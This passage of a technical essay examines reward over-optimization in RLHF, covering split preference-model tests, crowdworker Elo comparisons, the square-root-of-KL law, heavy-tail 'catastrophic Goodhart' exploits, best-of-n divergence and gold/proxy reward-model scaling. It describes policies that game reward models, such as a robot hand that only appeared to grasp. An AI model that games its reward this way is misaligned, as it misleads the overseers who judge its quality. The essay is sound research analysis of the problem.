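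Comparing the two PMs further would not reveal the missing 0.8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any number of automated judges. If the true quality of each answer were higher or lower by any amount, and each judge's error changed to compensate, all the scores would stay the same. In the example, a train PM score of 3 and a test PM score of 2.8 are equally consistent with a policy that gained 2 points of quality and one that gained 2.8. Distinguishing between the two requires information from outside the judges.

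The split-data design is well suited to detecting one of the four sources of mismatch, too little data. If a PM has picked up accidental patterns from a limited sample of noisy choices, a PM trained on a different sample will mostly have picked up different ones.

Comparing the scores of two preference models (PMs) only partly detects the effects of unfamiliar answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute over-optimization to such answers and show that a reward model's fitted parameters are no longer a sound estimate once the policy's answers have changed. Because Bai and colleagues split a single dataset to train the two PMs, the policy's answers became unfamiliar to both at the same time. The scores diverge only where the PMs make different errors on the new answers. On the electoral college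 question, several of Anthropic's PMs made the same error.

The design reveals nothing about biases that raters share or errors that raters miss, because both PMs learn from the same raters.

### Separate pretraining as a test

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) criticize Anthropic's experiment in *Helping or Herding?* because both preference models started from base models with the same pretraining data. They argue that this limits how much the two can differ and may make reward hacking look smaller than it is.

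They then measured the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text they learned from. They made five reward models from each language model for every task, which gave 25 per task at each size. One task used Anthropic's base helpfulness comparisons. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On helpfulness, their average accuracy was between 67 and 69 percent depending on size, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

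Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models stopped being interchangeable once the researchers optimized against them. They used one reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each helpfulness prompt, then scored the winner with the others. Reward models that shared the first model's pretraining gave its picks much higher scores than separately pretrained ones did, and this gap remained at all three reward model sizes. Two reward models with separate pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

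Anthropic's train and test preference models (PMs) correspond to the reward models with shared pretraining, so the test PM was probably a lenient check. How lenient is uncertain, because the largest reward models in this comparison had 3 billion parameters, while Anthropic's largest had 52 billion.

A separately pretrained judge is still not independent of a reward model if both learned from the same human choices. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated some of their trained policies with two judges. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had never seen that data and was only instructed to say which answer was better. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more reward hacking, with policies winning less often as they moved further from their starting point.

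Some errors were common to every reward model in the study. About 8 percent of the answers in the helpfulness comparisons were lists, and the share was much the same among chosen and rejected answers, so the raters showed no obvious preference for lists. After RLHF, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. This happened with three of five separately pretrained reward models, and again when the researchers averaged all five scores into a single reward. The reward models had all made the same mistaken extrapolation from the same comparisons, and a sixth trained on those comparisons might well have made it too.

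### Asking the crowdworkers

People's choices don't depend on the PMs' training, so they give a stricter test. Bai and colleagues applied it to their online models, which they had retrained roughly weekly on fresh comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted and chose between answers as they had when supplying training data, but the two answers always came from different models, usually snapshots (copies of the policy saved at different points in one training run). Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure which answer was better.

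The researchers converted the wins into Elo scores by finding the scores that made the observed results most probable. With two models, this is simple. If a later snapshot wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons against the initial policy, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 Elo points. With many snapshots, each gets one score, chosen so that the scores together fit all the pairings as well as possible.

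The PM's scores also predict the snapshot's Elo lead over the initial policy. The predicted lead is 174 times the amount by which the PM's average score for the snapshot's answers exceeds its average score for the initial policy's. If the PM is a reliable reward, the predicted and observed leads should match.

Crowdworkers preferred later snapshots of the policy to the initial one by a considerable margin, so training had worked. But the preference model (PM) had predicted a much larger margin.

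An earlier study of models that summarize text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had found worse disagreement between a reward model and people. It collected human preferences for policies that had optimized the reward model to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference fell as the reward model's scores rose. Anthropic's PM overestimated how much its policy had improved, but it correctly predicted an improvement.

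### Four estimates of one improvement

Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shortfall. The conversations in the crowdworkers' test differed from those used for the PM's prediction. Elo scores and PM scores may not add up on a single scale, as both systems assume they do. The PM may also have been wrong about how much people would like the policy's answers. To separate these reasons, they estimated the improvement over training in four ways.

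| Curve | Conversations | How the lead is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive PM prediction | Held-out prompts, one reply each | Average PM score, converted to Elo |
| Mean PM score on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' test chats | Average PM score, converted to Elo |
| PM ranking on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' test chats | Elo fitted to the PM's choices |
| Crowdworker preferences | Crowdworkers' test chats | Elo fitted to the crowdworkers' choices |

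Each row changes one thing from the row above it, so the drop between two neighboring curves gives the size of one effect.

Developers watch the naive prediction during training. It is based on single replies that the policy writes at the end of held-out conversations between earlier models and a rater. In the crowdworkers' test, the two snapshots being compared wrote the assistant's side of the whole conversation.

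When Bai and colleagues had the same PM score the answers from the crowdworkers' chats, the lead shrank a good deal. They call the effect surprisingly large and attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to it, but they don't explain why live chats would narrow the lead. One plausible reason is that a weak snapshot in a live chat often continues from a strong snapshot's earlier answers, which the crowdworker chose, and those answers may help it do better. Another is that crowdworkers reply to whatever the model has just written, so the later turns may be unlike the prompts the policy trained on.

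This part of the shortfall shows only that the policy's lead was larger on one kind of conversation than on another, not that the PM was wrong about any particular answer. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on the training curve, because users hold whole conversations with an assistant and do not ask it to finish other models' chats.

### Gaps of 2 and 2 that do not make 4

The third curve tests whether differences between PM scores can be added. Bai and colleagues give an example of three models, A, B and C, where A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points. Both leads may be perfectly calibrated, so that raters prefer A to B, and B to C, in 88 percent of comparisons. Subtracting C's score from A's gives a lead of 4 points, which predicts that raters will prefer A to C 98 percent of the time. But nobody has compared A with C, and Bai and colleagues expect the true lead to be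 less than 4.

Careless choices would be enough to cause this. If raters choose at random in one comparison out of ten, the worse model wins at least 5 percent of the time. The better model can then win at most 95 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points, so a lead of 4 could never appear in these raters' choices.

Bai and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of transitivity, but their example is still transitive. Preferences are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, and A still beats C if it wins 95 percent of the time where the formula predicts 98. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) distinguish transitivity from additivity, which the Elo system requires. Results are additive if the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Many real contests are transitive but not additive.

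Non-additive results can even put models in the wrong order. In one family of examples from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. If the narrow win rates are 51 percent and the lopsided one is 99 percent, player 2 wins far more games overall than player 1. Elo therefore rates player 2 higher, even though player 1 beats player 2 more often than not. If preferences are circular, the ratings also depend on who plays whom, as Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024). Snapshots from a single training run probably improve too smoothly to produce such odd results, but gaps might still fail to add over long chains of small improvements.

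To test whether using the preference model's rankings instead of its scores made a difference, Bai and colleagues had the model choose the better answer at every turn of the crowdworkers' chats. They counted each snapshot's wins and fitted Elo scores to them, as they had done with the crowdworkers' choices. The result hardly differed from the preference model's average scores on the same chats, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the choice between scores and rankings makes no significant difference.

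A PM gives each answer one number, so its choices within a given turn are always perfectly consistent. The third curve shows that putting those choices on an Elo scale loses little, but the crowdworkers' choices may fit the scale less well. If so, the effect is part of the last drop, between the PM's choices and the crowdworkers'.

### The shortfall that remains

The Elo scores from crowdworkers' judgments were lower still. Bai and colleagues had the PM and the crowdworkers judge the same answers in the same chats, and the PM favored the later snapshots more strongly than the people did. This is the study's best evidence that training had moved the policy towards answers the PM overrated. It is stronger than the split-data result because the crowdworkers do not share the PM's pretraining or its extrapolations. The failure occurred even in a PM that had already been trained on comparisons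 from earlier RLHF models, which Anthropic had collected to make its PMs more reliable at high scores.

Some of the remaining drop may be a matter of arithmetic, however. Suppose a later snapshot leads the initial policy by one PM point on average, and the lead varies from turn to turn, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. An average lead of one point corresponds to 174 Elo points. The PM would score the later snapshot's answer higher about 73 percent of the time, which gives almost the same Elo lead. But if the PM is perfectly calibrated, so that raters prefer each answer as often as the score gap predicts, they would choose the later snapshot's answer about 67 percent of the time, a lead of only 120 Elo points.

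The preference model (PM) makes no mistakes in this example, yet its two curves agree with each other and lie about 50 points above the crowdworkers'. One reason is that large score gaps affect people's choices less than they affect an average of scores. An answer that scores 5 points higher than its rival wins hardly more often than one that scores 3 points higher, but it raises the average much more. The PM also picks the same winner every time, while people with a slight preference often choose the other answer.

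Bai and colleagues don't include this among their three explanations. They could have checked it by averaging the PM's predicted probabilities across the pairs of answers and comparing that average with the crowdworkers' actual win rate. Any remaining difference would be a true error in the PM's predictions. Without this calculation, the last drop is only an upper limit on the PM's error in those chats, apart from a small correction for the discarded comparisons. Workers could not decide in those comparisons, so leaving them out makes the crowdworkers' Elo lead somewhat larger.

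The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that their quality probably improved. The PM learned from choices made throughout the project, so it may have correctly predicted the preferences of its average rater but not those of the people who tested the final models.

Afrin and Shihab describe a related problem with any test of this kind. When researchers measure judges against a noisy stand-in for true quality, the noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. To solve this, Afrin and Shihab use two stand-ins whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that can verify an answer and a judge that took no part in training. Anthropic's researchers might have served as a second set of judges for the snapshots, since their choices often differed from the crowdworkers'.

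Crowdworkers can detect where a preference model is wrong about their preferences, whether the cause is too little data or unfamiliar answers, but not their own biases or the errors they overlook. If they still liked dead web links, each one would raise the Elo score. Gao and colleagues treat this mismatch between the labels people give and what they intend as a separate source of over-optimization. Their example is a robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp a ball, which learned only to look as if it were grasping it. The people judging it saw a successful grasp, so asking them to judge it again would have confirmed their earlier judgments.

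## Theory: why reward rose with the square root of policy change

Bai and colleagues plotted each policy's preference model (PM) score against the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For much of training, the points fell close to a straight line, and the researchers report the same pattern in all their RLHF runs. When policies of different sizes trained against the same PM, their lines were roughly parallel. On such a line, a policy that gains one point by 4 nats of KL divergence will have gained two by 16 nats and three by 36, so each extra point requires a larger increase in KL divergence than the one before.

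A policy's PM score can rise in a perfectly straight line with the square root of policy change even if much or all of the gain is error. The mathematics gives no reason to expect the score to become erratic once the policy begins to exploit the PM's errors, so the regular pattern doesn't show that the gain is real.

### First order and second order

Bai and colleagues explain the linear relationship by comparing how the PM score and the KL divergence change near the start of training. Nobody had optimized the initial policy for the PM score, so there is no reason for it to be at a peak of that score. A small change in the right direction therefore raises the score in proportion to the size of the change. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where a smooth curve is flat. A small change therefore raises the divergence in proportion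 to the square of the change's size. As a result, the score grows with the square root of the divergence.

Suppose a policy gives each of two possible answers to a request half the time, and the PM scores one answer a point higher. If training moves the policy from 50–50 to 60–40 in favor of the better answer, the average score rises by 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.020 nats. At 70–30, the score has risen by 0.2 and the divergence is 0.082 nats, so doubling the step doubled the gain and roughly quadrupled the divergence.

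The argument also holds only if the policy keeps moving in one direction. If the policy changes its style in ways that the PM ignores, the KL divergence grows without raising the score.

### Whether the change was small

Bai and colleagues took the line in their data as a sign that most of RLHF training stays in the region where the policy change is small. This seems doubtful at first, because a divergence that typically stayed below 100 nats could still have reached tens of nats. At 25 nats, a trained policy's replies are on a geometric average about 70 billion times as probable as under the initial policy.

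The change looks less extreme token by token. The KL divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the trained policy writes. A divergence of 25 nats over 128 tokens, Anthropic's usual limit, is about 0.2 nats per token. In the example with two answers, that is the KL divergence between a 50–50 split and a shift to about 80–20, where the gain is only 3 percent below the straight line. A policy can therefore change each word choice moderately and still write replies that the initial policy would almost never have written.

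This defense is weaker when replies are short or the changes uneven. The split-data runs, which supplied the plots of the line, capped replies at 32 tokens. At that length, 25 nats would be nearly 0.8 nats per token, more than the 0.69 needed to turn a 50–50 choice into a certainty. Training can also concentrate its changes in a few tokens. Raising the chance that a reply opens with a particular word from 1 percent to 50 percent adds 1.6 nats at that one position, which is too large for an approximation that assumes small changes.

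### A case where the line is exact

Reward can rise in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence even when the policy changes a lot, as a simple case shows. Suppose that the PM's scores for the initial policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that training multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(t·r), where r is the answer's score and t sets the strength of the change, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is called exponential tilting. Among all policies with the same KL divergence from the initial one, the tilted policy has the highest average score. When t equals 1/λ, it also maximizes Anthropic's total reward, which is the PM score minus λ times the KL divergence.

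After tilting, the probability of a score r is proportional to:

e^(−(r − μ)² / 2σ²) × e^(t·r)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + tσ². The average score has therefore risen by tσ². The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal standard deviations is the squared difference between their means, divided by 2σ². Here that is (tσ²)² / 2σ², or t²σ²/2. Eliminating t from the two results gives:

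gain = σ × √(2 × KL)

With σ = 1, a divergence of 2 nats raises the score by 2 points, and a divergence of 8 nats raises it by 4. The formula is exact, so the plot of score against the square root of divergence is just as straight at 80 nats. A straight line is therefore no evidence that a policy has changed only a little.

For scores that do not follow a normal distribution, the same formula holds approximately when t is small. This recovers Anthropic's argument and also gives a value for the slope. The steepest initial line any policy can follow has a slope of σ√2, where σ is the spread of scores among the initial policy's answers to the same prompt. The more a model's answers vary in quality, the more it can gain from this kind of training.

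The formula also confirms that Anthropic's penalty was too weak to matter. With λ = 0.001 and σ = 1, the policy that maximized the total reward would have moved 500,000 nats, so something other than the penalty must have limited how far Anthropic's policies moved.

### The same line from a flawed score

Suppose that the PM's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.5, so that the score has a variance of 1.5. These proportions match the earlier example of the two preference models, with the shared error and the train PM's own error added together. Tilting by the PM's score raises the average of any other quantity by t times its covariance with that score. For true quality the covariance is 1, so average true quality rises by t while the average PM score rises by 1.5t. The KL divergence is 0.75t².

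| KL divergence (nats) | Square root | Gain in PM score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 6 | 4 |
| 27 | 5.20 | 9 | 6 |

The gains in PM score and true quality are both exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence. For each unit of that square root, the PM score rises by 1.73 points and true quality by 1.15. A researcher who plotted only the PM score against the square root would see a perfectly straight line and could not tell that a third of the gain was error.

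Error can account for a larger share of the gain in PM score. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the PM's error has a variance of 2 and tends to be highest on the worst answers, so that its covariance with true quality is −1. The PM's scores then have a variance of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and no covariance with true quality. The PM score still rises by σ√(2 × KL), which is 2 points at 2 nats and 4 points at 8, while true quality doesn't change. A PM that overrates fluent falsehoods, as Anthropic's did on the electoral college question, has some error of this kind. Anthropic's PM must have had a much weaker form of it than in this example, because crowdworkers did prefer the trained policies.

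This simple model doesn't fit one feature of Anthropic's results. If the PMs' errors were independent and normal, then from the first step the gap between the train and test PMs' scores would grow in proportion to the rise in score. Instead, the two PMs agreed closely at first and diverged later. Either the early gap was too small to see or, more likely, the errors were larger among high-scoring answers than the model assumes.

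### Whether the line is a ceiling

Bai and colleagues suggest, as one of their "bolder guesses", that the linear relation might be an upper bound on the reward a policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Youssef Mroueh, a researcher at IBM, proved a version of this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024). He showed that no policy can gain more than σ√(2 × KL) if the scores of the initial policy's answers are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that the average of e^(t(r − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t, where r is an answer's score and μ is the average score.

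The proof is short. A standard inequality relates the average of any quantity under two distributions, and applied to the PM score it gives:

t × gain ≤ KL + log(average of e^(t(r − μ)) under the initial policy)

By the sub-Gaussian condition, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, so the smallest value of the right side gives the tightest limit. With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, t = 2 and t = 8 both limit the gain to 5 points, while t = 4 gives the lowest limit, 4 points, which equals √(2 × 8).

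A similar bound holds for any PM whose scores lie between zero and a fixed maximum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives it as the maximum times √(KL/2). At 2 nats this already allows a gain as large as the whole scale, so the bound isn't useful beyond that point. Most PMs also have no fixed maximum, as Mroueh points out, because their final layer is unrestricted. The sub-Gaussian bound is therefore the relevant one for a policy tens of nats from its start.

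Bai and colleagues correctly guessed that a square-root ceiling exists, but their policies may not have reached it. In the ideal case the slope is σ√2. Some of a real policy's KL divergence comes from changes that the PM doesn't reward, such as a different choice among equally good phrasings. If only a quarter of the divergence comes from changes that raise the score, the slope is half as steep, but reward still rises linearly with the square root of the divergence.

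Later experiments confirm that ordinary RLHF does not reach the highest reward possible for a given amount of policy change. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested ABC, a method that spreads the reward over the tokens of a reply instead of giving it all at the end. At almost every KL divergence, ABC reached a higher reward than standard RLHF. In those runs, the path of standard RLHF bent into a hook instead of following a line, because the policy moved too far from its start and then had to come part of the way back.

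### An exact formula and the claim that it disproves the line

Researchers at Apple have since replaced the upper bound with an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence, and prove that:

gain = λ × Jeffreys divergence

The Jeffreys divergence is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial one plus the KL divergence of the initial policy from the trained one. The two usually differ because each averages over a different policy's answers. The result follows from the tilting formula, which implies that the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one is r/λ minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm over the trained policy's answers gives the first KL divergence, and averaging it over the initial policy's answers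 gives the negative of the second. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant, so the Jeffreys divergence equals the gain divided by λ.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim too much when they write that their theorem disproves the square-root scaling that Anthropic and others had observed. When scores are normal, λ is 1/t and both KL divergences are t²σ²/2, so the Jeffreys divergence is t²σ² and the gain is tσ², exactly as before. The gain isn't proportional to the Jeffreys divergence either, since λ shrinks as the policy moves further from its starting point. The exact formula gives the square-root law when scores are normal, and approximates it for small policy changes in any other case.

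The theorem shows that the law does not hold for every distribution of scores. The policy with two answers is a simple exception. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.5, and once it always gives the better answer, it has gained 0.5 points for a policy change of 0.69 nats. The straight line predicts a gain of 0.59 points. The curve bends because the policy has no better answers left to move towards, and a real policy's curve should bend for the same reason if its best answers are already common.

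Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured how close training methods come to the limit. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe replies to prompts that invite harmful ones. Best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 10,000, was at or near the limit throughout. PPO, the algorithm Anthropic used, and a newer relative called GRPO stayed far below it at every divergence tested, even though the researchers tried many settings of both and reported the best runs. If the same was true of Anthropic's much larger models, their lines were well below the limit. However, the scores came from the same reward model used for training, so coming closer to the limit means raising that model's score more efficiently, even where the score is wrong.

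### Scores with extreme values

Mroueh's bound fails when extremely high scores are more common than a normal distribution allows. If the tails are somewhat fatter, of a kind called sub-gamma, the bound gains a second term proportional to the KL divergence itself, so the reward may grow faster than the square root of the divergence. If the tail is heavy, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, the reward has no upper bound.

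Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a policy's scores have a heavy tail, another policy exists with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. Suppose that the chance of a score above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The average score is then 2, and one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy gives such answers one time in 200 and otherwise behaves as before. Because scores above 1,000 average 2,000, the policy's average rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only 0.04 nats. If scores were normal with σ = 1, a divergence of that size could raise the average by only about 0.3 points. If the new policy instead gave answers scoring above a million one time in 200,000, its average would also rise by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.00007 nats.

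A higher score from the preference model (PM) does not guarantee better answers. If the extreme scores are errors of the PM, the policy's replies are unchanged 199 times out of 200, and the PM greatly overrates the remaining one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A penalty on KL divergence does not prevent this, because the exploit adds almost no divergence. However, they also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit.

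To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens gave an ambiguous result. They then searched for token sequences that it would score too highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above an average reply, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1 percent of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. With a normal distribution and σ = 1, the same divergence would give a gain of 5 points. Such exploits therefore exist, but a policy can raise its score in other ways with much less KL divergence.

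These tests measured the whole score rather than the error, and covered two models that Anthropic didn't make. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so their optimistic theorem may not apply even where tails are light. The straight line in Anthropic's own data is some evidence about its PMs. If they had given wildly high scores to answers that the policy could easily reach, the score would have risen faster than the square root of policy change, and Bai and colleagues did not see this.

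### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

Best-of-n sampling gives a useful yardstick for these distances because anyone can picture what it does. Bai and colleagues put the best of 64 answers at log 64, or about 4.2 nats. The usual formula in later work is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the KL divergence is about 3.2 nats, roughly one nat less than log 64. A policy that always gave an answer from the best 64th of its possible answers would be exactly log 64 nats from where it started. Keeping the best of 64 draws changes the policy less, because more than a third of the time none of the draws falls in the best 64th.

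To derive the formula, let u be the share of the initial policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For an answer drawn from the initial policy, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density of u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

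The correction makes best-of-n look more efficient. When scores are normal with σ = 1, the best of 64 answers scores on average about 2.3 points above the mean. At the uncorrected 4.2 nats, the ceiling would be 2.9 points, and best-of-n would appear to miss a fifth of the possible gain. At the corrected 3.2 nats, the ceiling is 2.5 points, and the method is within about 7 percent of it. This agrees with the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

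Even the corrected formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this and shows that the true divergence can be much lower. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many draws the system takes, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the model almost never gives the same answer twice. Their bound puts the error for n = 64 below 0.1 nats if no single answer has a probability above about one in 80,000. A paragraph of advice about a new dog will usually meet that condition, but it fails when the model gives the same stock refusal to half of all harmful requests.

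In Anthropic's paper, Bai and colleagues judged, "very roughly and heuristically", that their online RLHF models performed about as well as best-of-64 sampling or better. Best-of-64 sampling is at most 3.2 nats from the initial policy. If the online models had moved tens of nats, they had changed several times as much for a similar improvement, and much of that change probably didn't improve the responses for the people judging them. The comparison is loose because the models and preference models in the best-of-n test came from an earlier stage of the project.

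### A limit set by the comparisons

All these formulas describe how fast the score can rise, and none takes account of how much the PM has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that factor. Their model has a very large set of possible answers, each with an independent and normally distributed true quality. A given prompt makes a fraction p of these answers relevant, and the developer has M human comparisons. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed:

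σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit is the familiar one. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the best available policy picks the best of those 2pM answers. The largest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Once the KL divergence passes log(1 + 2pM), further policy change can raise the PM score but not the limit on true quality.

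Anthropic's static dataset had about 140,000 comparisons. The limit is about 12.5 nats on the most generous assumption, that every answer is relevant to every prompt, and 5.6 nats if one answer in a thousand is relevant. Anthropic's policies may well have moved further than that. With p = 1, ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling on true quality by only about 9 percent.

The assumption that answers are independent is unrealistic, since a PM that has learned to give one invented web address a low score will give others low scores too. This generalization should push the real limit above the calculated one. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of the law anyway, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices and optimized against them by best-of-n sampling or tilting. Their formula explained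 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results and fitted better than assuming that gains grow in proportion to the data or to its square root. The experiment didn't include PPO, which uses KL divergence less efficiently than either method, so a developer couldn't safely use the formula to decide when to stop a PPO run.

Mroueh reaches a similar conclusion from the PM's errors. If the PM overrates answers more and more as the policy drifts, the upper bound on true quality is the square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. At large divergences, the subtracted term can outweigh the square-root term, so true quality may fall while the PM score is still climbing.

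### What the line is good for

Bai and colleagues offer their proposed uses of the square-root relationship as conjectures. The most practical is to predict a large training run from a small one. If the lines of reward against √KL are parallel for different policy sizes, a developer can train a small policy, measure its slope, and use that slope to predict the large model's reward from its score before training. For example, if the small policy gains 0.4 points per unit of √KL, it will have gained 2 points at 25 nats. A large policy that starts one point higher should also gain 2 points and keep its lead.

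The forecast's weak point is its assumption that the slopes will match. In the normal case the slope depends on the spread of scores among a model's answers and on how much KL divergence training wastes, and there is no general reason for either to be the same at every model size. Anthropic's lines may have been parallel because all the initial policies had learned to imitate the same 52-billion-parameter model. Forecasting from small models would take less compute, but their runs were also the unstable ones. Even a correct forecast would predict only the PM score, and a developer couldn't use it to determine how far the large policy could safely move from its starting point.

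Work by the Apple researchers Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggests a method that takes less compute because it needs no training. They show that the largest possible gain equals the covariance, over the initial policy's answers, between each answer's reward and the factor by which tilting would multiply its probability. A developer can estimate this gain by sampling answers from the initial policy and scoring them, usually with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt. The reward in the covariance doesn't have to be the one used for tilting. If people rated the sampled answers, the same calculation would estimate how much the best policy for the PM would improve those ratings, and so address the question that the straight line leaves open.

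The method only works for modest changes, because the sample has to contain some of the answers that the trained policy would give. Best-of-n sampling moves a policy about 6 nats with 1,000 draws per prompt and about 8 nats with 10,000. Moving it 25 nats would take about 200 billion draws per prompt.

Bai and colleagues also ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on a subset of what it could already do, a question they call "perhaps ill-defined". They suggest equating the second possibility with the region where reward is linear in √KL. The examples above don't support this criterion. Tilting only reweights existing answers, yet the policy with two answers leaves the line. With normally distributed scores, a tilted policy stays on the line at every distance, even where its typical answer is one the initial policy would have given once in billions of attempts,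 which few people would describe as something the model could already do.

The number of samples the initial model would need to match a policy's answers is a better guide to whether training taught a new skill than how closely reward follows a straight line when plotted against the square root of KL divergence. If the policy's answers are as good as the best of 64 from the initial model, the initial model could already produce them, and training has saved the user from having to sample. If nobody could find such answers by sampling, it makes little practical difference whether one calls the skill new. The KL divergence alone can't distinguish these cases, because most of it may come from changes of style.

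Bai and colleagues also wonder whether the linear relation would hold further from the starting policy if geodesic length in Fisher geometry replaced the square root of the KL divergence. Geodesic length is the length of the shortest path between two policies, measured by adding up many tiny steps. Among all possible probability distributions, this length never exceeds π, but the gain in the normal case has no limit, so the gain can't stay proportional to the length. The idea could only work for paths confined to policies that the network can represent. Near the starting policy, the two measures are nearly the same.

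Bai and colleagues also hope that predictable learning curves would help developers notice unexpected behavior. This seems right for one kind of failure. If the score suddenly rose above σ√(2 × KL), with σ measured on the initial policy's answers, the policy would have found answers more extreme than the sample suggested, as in the case Kwa and colleagues describe. A developer should look at those answers before training further. But the curve would give no warning of gradual over-optimization, in which real quality and the reward model's error rise together, because the score would stay on its expected line.

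## Simulated raters: what happened to true quality as the score kept rising

A developer can catch gradual over-optimization only by measuring real quality alongside the preference model's score. Human comparisons are expensive, so Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare only a few snapshots from each training run. Measuring one snapshot's win rate to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons. A curve with 20 points would need about 190,000, more than Anthropic collected for its whole study.

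In October 2022, six months after Anthropic's paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a large, frozen reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This gold model labeled pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against the proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer almost for free, they could compare the proxy's score with the true one at every stage of training.

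The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they optimized it with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000.

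### A rise, a peak and a fall

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in true reward over the initial policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold scores. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α sets how quickly true reward grows early on, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes it. For best-of-n sampling, the better formula was d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to about 6 nats, and it still predicted the gold score accurately when they tested it at 10 nats. The PPO formula can't hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried predicted distant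 points less well.

The location of the peak follows from the formula. The slope of R is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. True reward therefore peaks at:

d = e^(α/β − 1)

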